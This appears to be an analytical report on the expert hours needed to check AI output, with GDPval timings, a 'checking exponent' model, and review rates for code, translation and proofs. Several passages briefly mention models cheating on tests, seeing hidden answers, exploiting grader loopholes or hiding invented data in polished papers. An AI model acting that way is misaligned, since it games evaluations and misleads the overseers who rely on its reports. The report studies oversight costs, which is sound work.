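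Li and colleagues had to do this kind of repair on their earlier test. They fixed faulty tasks and graders, separated the grading program from the model's workspace, and checked successful runs for signs that the model had seen hidden answers. Most of this is engineering, but changes to criteria need a specialist again. For *OfficeTown* (2026), 71 experts in eight fields reviewed tasks and criteria, and their feedback covers 394 of the 406 final tasks. Its makers then adapted some tasks and criteria without further human review, so experts may not have approved all the final criteria.

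### Fields without an automatic test

A program can check whether code runs or a number is right. 凤凰网 points out that no such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies pay professionals to write detailed criteria for judging them. A researcher told Epoch AI that even in software, many solutions pass the tests but some involve better design decisions than others. Foody thinks cybersecurity needs less human grading than most fields because one AI system can attack while another defends. People still need to design realistic settings.

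Criteria make work in other fields partly checkable, but a model usually has to apply them. Mercor sometimes checks the model's scores against people's preferences among the same attempts, which brings back some of the direct grading that the verifier was meant to replace. Some work is hard to simulate at all. Foody says most people he asks say 60 to 70% of their job involves other people, while he estimates that only about 1% of tests measure this.

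Longer tasks will raise the cost of every verifier. Foody expects developers to want tasks that take a person 100 or even 1,000 hours. At $171 an hour, paying an expert to solve a 100-hour task once would cost a client about $17,000. Spread over 320 attempts, that solution adds 19 minutes of expert time to each. A developer could skip the expert solution and rely on criteria alone, but if every model failed, nobody would know whether the task was possible.

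## How the time to check AI work grows with the length of the task

Checking time appears in the identity as a single number, but it may rise as models take on longer tasks. The checking exponent, e, describes how fast:

**checking time = k × (completion time)^e**

The constant k sets the overall level of checking time. Doubling the completion time multiplies checking time by 2^e, so checking time stays the same if e is 0, grows by 41% if e is 0.5, doubles if e is 1 and grows 2.3-fold if e is 1.2. A 400-hour task is 50 times as long as an eight-hour one, and checking it would take about 7 times as long if e is 0.5, 50 times as long if e is 1 and 110 times as long if e is 1.2.

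### What makes the exponent small or large

The exponent is near 0 when a program can check whether the work is right. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) tests AI agents on 20 software projects, such as rebuilding an existing library or product, that would take a human expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours each. Automatic checks scored all 1,300 attempts, so a 400-hour project took no more human checking per attempt than a 40-hour one. On some projects, an AI agent also uses the finished product to judge its look and feel, which ordinary tests can't easily do. A proof checker can likewise verify a formal mathematical proof of any length.

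In these cases, people still have to write the tests. This probably takes longer for bigger projects, though the identity counts that time as task writing. People also investigate suspicious results. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR staff and language models flag attempts in which a model may have cheated, and several reviewers then check them. Most professional work has no such test. *VeriHarness* (2026), a study of how a model can check its own long pieces of work, notes the same limit for complex tasks in general.

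The exponent is about 1 when a person has to inspect every part and each part takes about the same time. For example, METR doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour math problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could work on them in parallel, but checking them all still takes 1,000 times as long as checking one.

The exponent can exceed 1 when the parts of a task affect each other. Suppose a reviewer spends six minutes on each section of a report and one minute checking each pair of sections for contradictions. A report with 10 sections has 45 pairs and takes 105 minutes. A report with 20 sections has 190 pairs and takes 310 minutes. Doubling the length nearly triples the checking time, which corresponds to an exponent of about 1.6. METR's typical long task also has interacting parts, since it involves debugging a complex system in which each fix exposes new problems that make sense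 only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

Feng and Liu (2026), in *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*, give a different reason for a high exponent. They argue that reviewing someone else's 200-line script takes more focused effort than writing it, because the reviewer has to reconstruct the logic that the author worked out while writing. Checking time therefore grows with the depth of the reasoning as well as the length of the output, and a reviewer who skips a step may miss an error that affects everything after it. The exponent is above 1 if longer tasks also involve deeper reasoning, and about 1 if they only contain more of the same. Feng and Liu didn't time any reviewers.

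### GDPval's two timings

For the 220 GDPval tasks that OpenAI made public, Patwardhan and colleagues report that a professional needs 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to judge a model's work on it. Judging therefore takes about 27% as long as doing the task. At median wages, doing the task costs $361 and judging costs $86.

OpenAI measured the two times differently. The experts who wrote the tasks reported the completion time of 404 minutes, and other professionals in the same occupation reviewed and corrected their reports. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that the experts may have guessed too high or too low. Software recorded the grading time of 109 minutes, which is how long graders spent on a task the first time they graded it. The ratio of grading time to completion time is 0.27, but it would be 0.36 if the true completion time were a quarter shorter and 0.22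 if it were a quarter longer.

The paper contains a second average for the same 220 tasks, 9.49 hours, which lowers the ratio to 0.19. The two averages may weight the tasks differently.

The 109 minutes also includes the time a grader spent reading the request and any reference files, comparing at least two deliverables (one of them by a human professional) and writing a detailed justification. Judging one more deliverable for the same task would probably take much less time.

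Even a perfectly measured ratio wouldn't determine the exponent, because it gives only one point on the curve, and curves with any exponent can pass through that point. The four curves in the table all pass through GDPval's averages.

| Completion time | Checking time at e = 0 | At e = 0.5 | At e = 1 | At e = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 109 minutes | 30 minutes | 8 minutes | 5 minutes |
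| 404 minutes (GDPval's average) | 109 minutes | 109 minutes | 109 minutes | 109 minutes |
| 40 hours | 1.8 hours | 4.4 hours | 11 hours | 15 hours |
| 400 hours | 1.8 hours | 14 hours | 108 hours | 244 hours |

The first row makes the extreme curves look unlikely for short tasks. An expert is unlikely to spend 109 minutes checking half an hour's work, and five minutes is hardly enough to read a request and compare two answers. A more plausible curve adds a fixed amount of time to an amount that grows with the task. If every judgment takes 40 minutes of reading plus 17% of the completion time, the average GDPval task still takes 109 minutes to check. The exponent would then be about 0.6 around the average task and 0.9 around a 40-hour task. Extrapolating from short tasks alone would therefore understate the time needed to check long ones.

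Checking time also shouldn't go far above completion time, because a checker can do the task independently and compare the results. Starting from GDPval's ratio of checking time to completion time, the two become equal at tasks of about 92 hours with an exponent of 1.5, and about 4,700 hours with an exponent of 1.2. In *HANSEL* (2026), a user study of how people verify answers found by web-browsing agents, some participants checked by redoing the task in a browser without relying on the agent's answer. But redoing a task shows whether the AI's work is right only if the two results can be compared, which is difficult when, for example, two lawyers write different memos that are both good.

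### The missing data on checking time by length

To calculate the exponent, a researcher needs checking times at two or more task lengths:

**e = log(C₂ ÷ C₁) ÷ log(T₂ ÷ T₁)**

where C is checking time and T is completion time. If graders took 60 minutes on two-hour tasks and 120 minutes on eight-hour tasks, the exponent would be log 2 ÷ log 4, or 0.5.

OpenAI probably has the data to measure how grading time grows with task length, since the public GDPval tasks range from half an hour to 100 hours and the monitoring software recorded grading times. But Patwardhan and colleagues break down only the models' win rates by task length, not the grading times. The win rates are highest for tasks under two hours and fall steadily after that.

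Other measurements help less. Participants in *HANSEL* took significantly different amounts of time to verify different tasks, but that doesn't show whether length was the reason. The clip comparisons by Christiano and colleagues imply an exponent of about 1, but the clips lasted only seconds. Code reviewers and editors usually publish review rates per line or page, not per hour of the original work. Without better data, estimates of expert hours should cover a range of exponents that includes 1.

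### When checking uses up the time saved

Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated how much time a professional would save by letting a model try a task once and redoing the work if the result isn't good enough:

**expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H**

A professional takes 404 minutes to do the task. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast, so it takes about 4.5 minutes, and reviewing its work takes 109 minutes. Graders preferred GPT-5's work to the human professional's 39% of the time, and the calculation assumes that the professional does the task themselves the other 61% of the time. The expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. This saves the professional 44 minutes, making the work 1.12 times as fast.

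| Model | Win rate | Speed gain without checking | Speed gain with one try, then redoing | Speed gain with repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327-fold | 0.87-fold | 0.46-fold |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186-fold | 1.02-fold | 1.06-fold |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161-fold | 1.08-fold | 1.28-fold |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90-fold | 1.12-fold | 1.39-fold |

A value below 1 means that using the model takes longer than doing the work alone. The method saves time only if the win rate is above (M + R) ÷ H, which is about 28% for GPT-5. Even a model that always won would make the work only 3.6 times faster, because the professional would still spend 109 minutes reviewing each piece.

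The checking exponent determines how this limit changes as tasks get longer. If a task takes a professional 40 hours, and the model is still 90 times as fast and never fails, the limit rises to about 18-fold at an exponent of 0, stays at 3.6-fold at 1, and falls to about 2.5-fold at 1.2. If the model wins only 39% of the time, the gain disappears at an exponent of 1.2. GDPval also measured lower win rates on longer tasks, which reduces the gain on those tasks.

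Some of the assumptions make models look less useful than they are. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that on a second try, a professional would improve the instructions and review faster. The formula also treats every result that doesn't beat the human's as a failure, even though graders most often judged GPT-5's losing work usable but weaker. They rated about 29% of the losing work bad or catastrophic. A professional who redid only that part would redo about 18% of all tasks, for a 2.2-fold gain. On the other hand, the formula leaves out the harm from serious errors. Graders rated about 3% of the losing work catastrophic, and the harm from a bad medical instruction that a reviewer misses can far outweigh the hours saved.

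### The cost of grading one model

GDPval's graders didn't stop at one judgment per task. OpenAI had each model produce three answers to each task and asked three people to grade each answer, which makes nine comparisons per task. Grading one model would then take

**220 tasks × 9 comparisons × 109 minutes ≈ 3,600 hours**

or 1.8 full-time years. At $86 per judgment, that comes to about $170,000 in wages, before any vendor's share or premium for scarce skills. OpenAI graded seven models, which on the same basis would take about 25,000 hours.

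The actual number of hours was probably lower, because the 109 minutes covers only a grader's first look at a task and graders could rank several deliverables at once. OpenAI didn't publish the split of the 109 minutes. If, for illustration, 49 minutes went into the request and files and 30 into each of two deliverables, ranking the human's work together with answers from seven models would take 289 minutes, or 41 per model. The hours per model would then fall from 3,600 to about 1,360.

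Repeated grading makes the win rate more precise. With one comparison per task, grading would take 400 hours, and a 39% win rate would have a standard error of about 3.3 percentage points. Nine independent comparisons per task would reduce the error to 1.1 points, but the true improvement is smaller because graders of the same task tend to agree for the same reasons. A developer that only wants to know whether a new model is clearly better could save most of the hours by making fewer comparisons per task, but a developer comparing two similar models would need the extra precision.

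If GDPval's tasks were ten times as long, grading one model with nine comparisons per task would still take 3,600 hours if checking time did not grow with task length (an exponent of 0). It would take about 11,400 hours if checking time grew with the square root of task length (0.5), and 36,000 hours, or 18 years of full-time work, if it grew in proportion to task length (1).

### The argument that human effort stays proportional to task size

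Liang (2026) argues in *The Novelty Bottleneck* that the human effort in AI-assisted work stays proportional to the size of the task as long as some of the task is new to the AI. Better AI lowers the effort per unit of work, but total effort still grows linearly with task size. If this applies to checking, experts can't expect longer tasks to need less checking time per unit of work.

Liang divides a task into E decisions and human effort into four jobs: specifying what is wanted, checking the output, correcting errors and splitting the task into pieces.

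| Premise | What happens if it fails, according to Liang |
|---|---|
| Decisions are independent, and each needs a similar amount of instruction | One high-level instruction settles many decisions, which could cut effort a great deal but leaves it nearly proportional to task size |
| Each decision is either new or routine to the AI, and a constant share is new | Effort stays proportional, because every decision still has some chance of needing a person |
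| A person has to inspect at least a fixed share of the output | Tests or proof checkers can make checking time constant |
| The person knows in advance what they want | In exploratory work, people need to be involved more |
| The AI doesn't learn during the task | Effort could grow much more slowly than the task |

Under these premises, each of the four jobs takes a fixed amount of effort per decision, so the total effort is a constant times E. Liang calls this "essentially bookkeeping" and says the premises build in the proportionality. The simulations produce exponents between 0.999 and 1.004, but they use the same premises, so they can't test whether those premises are right.

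The simulated effort also depends on constants that Liang chose. In the case with the least novelty, a decision takes an average of 0.377 units of human effort: only 0.05 for checking, about 0.23 for correcting errors and about 0.10 for specifying the new decisions. If checking takes a larger share in practice, as GDPval's ratio suggests it might, the argument depends more on the inspection premise.

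Liang cites several studies of AI in real work. In one, a METR trial, 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks and took 19% longer with AI tools than without. This fits the claim that checking and specifying can cancel out the time saved. But Liang's claim is about how effort grows with the size of a task, which a comparison of average times with and without AI doesn't show.

Whether a reviewer needs to inspect a fixed share of the output depends on the purpose of the check. A developer who wants 95% confidence that a model gets at least 99% of its decisions right needs about 300 random checks without an error, the same number as for catching a loophole that a model uses in 1% of its attempts. The checking time is the same whether the model made 3,000 decisions or 300,000. But an error rate of 1% would leave 3,000 errors in the longer piece. If any one of them could ruin the result, as a wrong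 clause in a merger contract might, someone has to inspect nearly everything.

The exponent also depends on what the expert judgment is for. Developers can measure a model's average skill from a sample of its work, while finding rare but unacceptable behavior requires checking much more of it.

Liang also argues that trust can't remove the need to inspect, because learning how far to trust an AI takes experience in proportion to the work. This argument is less convincing when an organization uses the same model for thousands of tasks, since the first few hundred can show where the model is reliable.

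How often a person has to check a task depends on how reliable the model is at each step. If each step succeeds with probability p, the chance that E steps all succeed is p^E. At 99% per step, a 100-step task succeeds only 37% of the time. To keep the chance of success between checks at 80% or more, a person has to check every log 0.8 ÷ log p steps. Liang concludes that the number of checks grows in proportion to task length. This is true for a given model, but the number falls quickly as models become more reliable. The interval between checks is 22 steps at 99% reliability, 223 steps at 99.9% and about 2,230 steps at 99.99%. A 1,000-step task would need 45 checks at 99% reliability and four at 99.9%.

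If models become more reliable as fast as their tasks get longer, the number of checks per task could stay constant. But each check would then cover more work, so it may take longer, and the checking exponent determines how much longer.

The time needed to check a long run also depends on whether the expert reads only the final output or the work behind it as well. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris et al., 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, analyzes an AI agent's attempt to write a machine learning paper. The agent and its 79 sub-agents generated almost 13 million tokens. At three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, reading all of it would take about 650 hours. Reading the finished paper takes a tiny fraction of that time, but a polished paper can hide invented data or a failed experiment. To find these, a reviewer has to look at the work behind it.

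Pilditch and colleagues say that reviewers have to connect events far apart in the record of a run, and that review time can't grow in proportion to the volume of these records. Their software uses models to label phases of the run on a timeline, with links to the original text. Limits on reviewers' time can also distort measurements of how review time grows with task length. If every reviewer has two hours for a job, the measured exponent will be near 0, however long a sound judgment would have taken.

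### Checking in stages

Instead of waiting for a finished result, a person can check the work at several points along the way. If a task is split into m equal parts, and checking each part follows the same curve as checking a whole task, the total checking time changes by a factor of

**m^(1 − e)**

If checking time is proportional to task length raised to an exponent, checking a 40-hour task in eight equal parts takes 2.8 times as long as one final check when the exponent is 0.5, the same time when it is 1, and about a third less when it is 1.2. But the exponent can be high because the parts affect each other, and someone who checks them separately can miss a contradiction between them. Much of the apparent saving may then come from skipping necessary checks.

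Staged checking can still save time by catching errors before the AI builds on them. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) tested this with 48 people who supervised simulated AI agents as they filled an online shopping cart, edited images or played a cooking game, in 8 to 16 steps. Participants checked only the final result in one condition, while in the other the agent also stopped at points chosen by a model that compared the time for a check with the expected time to find and redo a mistake.

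To choose when to check, Zhou and colleagues calculated the expected time from each step to the end of the task. If the next check finds no error, the person continues. If it finds one, the person inspects the steps since the last check until they find the first mistake, corrects it, and waits while the agent redoes everything after it. Zhou and colleagues worked backward from the last step to find the schedule with the lowest expected total time.

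Staged checking shortened the average task by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds. The saving was 17% for shopping, 16% for the game and 7% for image editing. Most of the saving came from tasks with early errors, which took about 29% less time. Tasks with errors in the middle took about 2% less time, and those with late errors took 4.5% longer because the extra checks came before the error. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred staged checking.

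The savings in expert hours are smaller than these. Participants spent about 54 seconds of the average task checking the result and looking for errors, and the agent's work took the other 78% of the time. Redoing fewer steps mainly saves waiting time, which is of little benefit to an expert who can work on something else while the agent runs. Staged checking also increased the time spent on the checks themselves. Looking for the source of errors took 17% less time, but this was already a small part of the total.

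The experiment also gives indirect evidence about the checking exponent. Each check took 38% less time when participants only had to consider the most recent steps. If a typical check covered half as many steps as a final check, the exponent would be about 0.7, and if it covered a quarter as many, about 0.35. The rise in total checking time also suggests an exponent below 1. But some checks followed corrections, and all were short comparisons of a screenshot with a list of actions, which take much less work than a lawyer's check of a long memo.

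The method works best when a correct intermediate result means that every earlier step was correct, as Zhou and colleagues assume. They suggest that grouping steps into larger blocks could then make finding an error much faster. With 16 steps, a person who always checks the middle of the remaining steps can find the first error in four checks. The assumption can fail in professional work, where later information can overturn a step that looked right when someone checked it. For example, a document found in week three of a legal case may change the meaning of a contract reviewed in week one.

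### Timing humans on test tasks

To find out how long a task takes a person, someone has to do it. The exponent for this work is therefore 1 by construction, and no amount of skill in judging changes that. It can be higher if people fail more often on longer tasks, because failed attempts also take time:

**timing hours = completion time × successful attempts needed ÷ success rate**

Kwa and colleagues estimated the length of their longer software tasks from successful attempts only, and 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. At that success rate, if failed attempts last as long as successful ones, timing three successes on an eight-hour task takes about 47 hours. Timing three on a 160-hour task takes about 940 hours, so ten such tasks would take 9,400 hours and cost over $1 million in pay at $111 an hour.

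The human time that long tasks take limits measurement of AI performance on them. In its January update, METR (2026) increased its task set from 170 to 228 tasks, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only five of those 31, compared with six of the previous 14, and relied on estimates for the rest. Timing three successful human attempts at each of the 31 would take at least 1,450 hours, more than half the time spent on all the attempts in the original study. METR now warns that measurements of time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

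The 40 to 400 hours per project in *SWE-Marathon* are also estimates, since doing all 20 projects once would take 800 to 8,000 hours. METR thinks its measured times are probably too high, because its contractors know less about a task than people who do similar work every day.

Using experts' estimates of completion times would also distort the measured checking exponent. If the estimates are too high for some tasks and too low for others, checking time appears to grow more slowly with completion time than it does. When random errors make up a third of the variance in the logarithms of the estimated times, a true exponent of 1 is measured as about 0.67.

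## How fast people review code, text and proofs

Programmers, translators and mathematicians have long checked each other's work, and some have recorded how fast they check and how much they miss. Their records show roughly how much one person can check in an hour before accuracy drops, but they aren't enough to determine the checking exponent.

### Code inspection before AI

Michael Fagan of IBM published the first formal method for inspecting code in 1976. A team plans the inspection, gets an overview, prepares, inspects the code together, fixes it and follows up, according to *The End of Code Review* (2026). *Inspection rate*, a University of Washington lecture slide, gives the usual pace as 500 statements an hour in the overview, 125 in individual preparation, and 90 to 125 in the meeting. At that pace, 500 statements take each person 9 to 11 hours, so a team of four spends about 40 person-hours,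 or one for every 12.5 statements. A million lines would take about 40 person-years.

On the IBM system that Fagan studied, inspectors found 38 defects per thousand lines of code, while unit tests, which run small pieces of a program separately, found 8 (*Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020)).

The best data on what happens at higher speeds comes from companies whose developers log their time and every defect. *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (Nichols, 2020) analyzed such logs from 35 industrial projects. The table shows two of the organizations, one in avionics and one in business software. In both, developers reviewed their own code before colleagues inspected it.

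| Who checked the code | Lines per hour | Share of defects present that they removed |
|---|---|---|
| Avionics, authors | 709 | 14% |
| Avionics, colleagues | 214 | 68% |
| Business software, authors | 332 | 25% |
| Business software, colleagues | 64 | 65% |

Nichols attributes the avionics authors' entire 14% to a static analysis tool, a program that scans code for known kinds of error. Authors tend to overlook their own mistakes, so speed can't explain the whole difference between them and their colleagues. The business software inspectors worked at less than a third of the avionics inspectors' speed and found no more, so going slower stops helping at some point.

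Fast code review can add more repair time than it saves in reading. Suppose 1,000 lines contain 50 defects, a typical number for new code. Inspecting them at 214 lines an hour takes 4.7 hours and removes 34 defects, while reviewing them at 709 lines an hour takes 1.4 hours and removes 7. The faster review saves 3.3 hours but leaves 27 more defects. Nichols's avionics teams needed 0.13 hours to fix a defect found in inspection, 0.44 hours for one found in unit testing, and 3.94 hours for one found in system testing, when the whole product runs. Even if unit tests caught all 27, fixing them would take about eight hours longer than fixing them at inspection. If an expert's wrong grade goes into training data, later tests may never catch it, and the model learns from it.

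In GDPval, judging a piece of work took about 27% as long as doing it. The five avionics projects in Nichols's data produced about 1.3 million new or changed lines in 71,700 hours, or 19 lines an hour, counting everything from requirements to deployment. Having one colleague inspect the code at 214 lines an hour adds about 9% to that time. Coding alone went at 106 lines an hour, so the inspection takes half as long as the coding. The ratio of checking time to completion time therefore depends heavily on how much of the work the completion time includes.

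Other studies put the limit for careful reading at a few hundred lines of code an hour. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) examined two sets of 371 and 246 programs, whose developers had reviewed their own code following a strict personal routine. Code reviews at 200 lines an hour or less found more than half of the defects.

In the largest study, 50 Cisco developers carried out 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines of code in ten months, and the review software logged their time. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* recommends reviewing at most 200 to 400 lines at a time, no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour, for no more than 60 to 90 minutes. Above 450 lines an hour, reviewers found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases, according to a summary on mikeconley.ca. The maker of the review software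 wrote the study and gains if companies review all their code, but the limits it recommends are stricter than its customer's practice. Cisco's reviews averaged 1,280 lines, more than three times the recommended maximum, although a few very large reviews may account for much of that.

Cisco's reviewers found about 15 defects an hour. If that rate holds, finding all 50 defects in 1,000 lines of new code would take 3.3 hours. That is about 300 lines an hour, close to the recommended pace.

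Reported speeds aren't always comparable. In *Inspection and Test Process Integration Based on Explicit Test Prioritization Strategies* (2013), inspectors read about 630 lines an hour, but the count included blank lines and comments, and each inspector used a checklist focused on particular parts of the code.

Even a slow reader working alone misses many errors. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2007) reviews laboratory experiments in which individuals usually caught 40% or less of the defects in a program. In one of them, individuals found 23% of the planted errors and teams of three found 44%. In Panko's own spreadsheet experiment, individuals found 63% and teams of three found 83%. If team members had missed errors independently, the teams would have found 54% and 95%. They did worse because people tend to miss the same errors.

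### Code review since AI began writing the code

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output of merged (accepted) pull requests within a year, and the company paid for AI coding tools without limits. By April 2026, AI had written about 90% of pull requests, and the average active developer opened 44.3 a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025.

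Total volume grew 3.1-fold because the number of active developers also grew, but the number of people who reviewed code grew only 1.5-fold. The table shows how the company coped with the extra volume.

| | Before the AI rollout | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with at least one human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that a person approved without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
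| Pull requests with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

People didn't review less in total. The share of pull requests with human comments fell from 39% to 21%, but there were 3.1 times as many pull requests, so about 1.7 times as many received human comments. The number of reviewers grew almost as much, and the median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month. Silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, so their number grew about ninefold.

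Reviewers couldn't keep up with the amount of code being changed. The average developer changed 5,246 lines a month before the rollout and 12,505 in April 2026. At 200 lines an hour, one careful review of each developer's changes would have taken about 26 hours a month before the rollout and 63 hours in April 2026, and the latter is more than a third of a working month. Even at 500 lines an hour, Cisco's upper limit, the April changes would have taken about 25 hours. Some of the changed lines are machine-made or trivial and don't need careful review, but a second reviewer would double the total.

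After the mandate, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They received about 9% more human comments but didn't go through more rounds of revision. Pull requests probably spend most of the time between first review and merge waiting in a queue, so the 20% can't be used as an estimate of extra checking time. He and colleagues didn't measure how long reviewers spent reading. The slowest tenth of pull requests that received human comments took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge before the rollout, 114 hours at the peak, and about 73 hours in 2026.

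The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the same part of the code, as one would expect if AI-written code had no more faults than usual. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that this evidence misses incidents, slow decay and faults that nobody has noticed yet.

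The revert rate may also have stayed flat because review caught few serious defects to begin with. *The End of Code Review* cites research at Microsoft in which ordinary code review rarely caught deep logic errors and was mostly useful for sharing knowledge and keeping code easy to maintain. In that case, the loss from dropping much of the review would show up later rather than in the short-run revert rate, when engineers have to change code that none of them has read.

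Studies of other projects disagree on how much extra work AI-written code takes to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-written code than on human-written code, while He and colleagues found no difference. Open-source projects often have no record of human review. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026), 61% of 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from other agents, and 16% had some visible human participation. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), changes that people made with AI also mostly closed without an explicit review, and those from developers with little stake in the code went through faster than those from core members. Someone may still have read the changes that have no recorded review,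 since a maintainer can read a small change and merge it without commenting.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found the same trend in leading open-source AI projects, where human comments per line of code fell as output grew. AI-written pull requests got fewer reviews, but the gap disappears when each contributor is weighted equally, so a few very active accounts probably cause most of it. They quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who says he barely looks at raw code anymore.

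One proposal limits the hours by auditing only a sample of research work. Independent auditors question the people responsible for each piece, without AI help, in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. If a quarter of all work would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of catching at least one failure. If 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. The meetings would take each participant about 26 hours in the first case and 135 in the second, and the auditors would also have to study the work beforehand. A passed audit shows that somebody understands the work, but the code may still contain errors.

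### Text

Engineers have also applied formal inspection to requirements and other documents. *A literature survey of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) gives the best rate as about 300 words (one page) an hour, with a range of 60 to 540. At that pace, an inspector looks for contradictions and gaps as well as wrong words.

Proofreaders and translation revisers work much faster because they look for less. Proofreaders look for slips in a finished text, and the usual planning figure is about 2,000 to 3,000 words an hour. Revising a translation, where a second translator compares it with the original sentence by sentence, is usually planned at about 1,000 words an hour. These figures are rules of thumb rather than measurements, and they vary with the language and the subject. They rarely come with an estimate of the share of errors that the reader catches.

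Correcting machine translation, or post-editing, is the oldest large-scale case of people checking machine output. Agencies commonly plan on about 5,000 words a day, or roughly 650 an hour, when the result has to match a human translation. Translators working from scratch produce 2,000 to 2,500 words a day, or about 300 an hour, so post-editing takes nearly half as long as translating from scratch. It also takes longer per word than revising a human translation, partly because machine translations need more correction.

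Plitt and Masselot measured the gain from post-editing machine translations at the software company Autodesk in 2010. Twelve translators worked for two days on the company's texts, and the software timed every sentence. Post-editing raised their output by 74% on average, which cut the time per word by 43%, but the gain varied a lot between translators. The conditions favored machine translation, because Autodesk had trained the system on its own earlier translations.

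Translation agencies also sell light post-editing, in which the editor corrects errors of meaning and leaves clumsy sentences alone. It is faster because the customer has agreed to a lower standard. A reviewer who approves a pull request without comment may also be applying a lower standard, but one that nobody agreed to. Older translation systems made errors that looked wrong on the page, but a current model can write a smooth sentence that means something different from the original. An editor who reads only the translation will miss the error.

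### Mathematics

Proof checking has no standard rate comparable to lines of code per hour. A 2018 survey by Publons, a company that tracked peer review, found that the median reviewer spent about five hours on a report, but the survey covered all fields. Referees of mathematics papers are supposed to follow the argument itself, and journals often take six months to a year or more to accept a paper. Most of that time is waiting, and the referee's working time could be anything from an afternoon to several weeks.

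The proof of the Kepler conjecture is at the upper end of review time. The conjecture is that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the way grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74%. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, with roughly 300 pages of text and a large body of computer calculation. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to twelve referees, who reported after about four years that they were 99% certain it was right but could not certify all the calculations. The journal published it in 2005. Hales also led a project, from 2003 to August 2014, to write the whole argument in a formal language that a computer can check. He had estimated that this would take 20 person-years, or 40,000 hours.

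A formal proof consists of steps small enough that a program called a proof checker can confirm each one by fixed rules. Lean, a widely used language for such proofs, includes a checker. If the checker accepts a proof, referees don't need to search it for gaps.

A reader still has to check that the formal statement matches the original claim. For the Kepler conjecture, the formal statement is roughly that if points are all at least 2 apart, a ball of radius r contains at most πr³ ÷ √18 + c × r² of them, for some constant c. A mathematician has to see that the points are the centers of balls of radius 1, that the term with c accounts for balls near the edge and becomes negligible as r grows, and that π ÷ √18 is the 74% density in the original conjecture. This takes some expertise but very little time compared with reading the proof.

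An error in a theorem's statement can be hard to spot. In Lean, dividing by zero gives 0, and subtracting 3 from 2 in the natural numbers also gives 0, so a formula copied from a textbook can mean something else in cases its writer forgot. If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, the checker will accept a proof of any conclusion, and the theorem establishes nothing. A reader also has to trace each definition back to ones that other people have already checked.

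In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). *Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) reports that the results covered 372 families of problems and had reached different stages of verification, and that OpenAI later revised or withdrew some. It adds that even with a formal proof, a person still has to decide whether the encoded statement represents the intended problem and what the result contributes.

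No one has published how long it would take to check the manuscripts, but under the assumptions below, the total depends heavily on whether they have formal proofs. At Publons's figure of five hours each, reading all 722 once would take about 3,600 hours. If a referee needed a 40-hour week to follow each new proof, which is plausible for research mathematics, the total would be about 28,900 hours, or 14 full-time years. If every manuscript had a formal proof and a specialist needed two hours to check the statement and its definitions, the total would be about 1,400 hours. Results in the same family probably share definitions, which would shorten this further.

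The saving shrinks quickly if some manuscripts lack a formal proof. If half of them have one, 361 manuscripts take 2 hours each and the other 361 take 40 hours each. The total is about 15,200 hours, 95% of it spent on the half without formal proofs. Fewer people can review the manuscripts with formal proofs than can do ordinary refereeing, because they need to know both the field and the formal language.

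### One day of output from a fast system

Suppose an AI system writes 100 tokens a second, or 8.64 million a day, and a tenth of them end up in finished work. The finished work would amount to 648,000 words at three quarters of a word per token, 86,400 lines of code at ten tokens a line, or 43 mathematics manuscripts of 15,000 words each. A tenth is generous for research, since the agent in the study by Pilditch and colleagues used almost 13 million tokens on a single paper. The hours in the table are proportional to this share.

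The day's tokens cost about $130 at the $15 per million that customers paid for Grok 4's output. Reading the code carefully once, at 200 lines an hour, takes 432 hours, or a working day for 54 people, and costs about $48,000 in pay at $111 an hour. The 40-hour and two-hour mathematics rows use the assumed times from the manuscripts above.

| Kind of check | Rate | Errors found | Hours for one day's output |
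|---|---|---|---|
| Code, formal inspection by a team of four | 12.5 lines per person-hour | 38 per thousand lines at IBM | 6,900 |
| Code, colleagues' inspection, business software (Nichols) | 64 lines an hour | 65% | 1,350 |
| Code, careful review (Kemerer and Paulk) | 200 lines an hour | Over half | 432 |
| Code, colleagues' inspection, avionics (Nichols) | 214 lines an hour | 68% | 404 |
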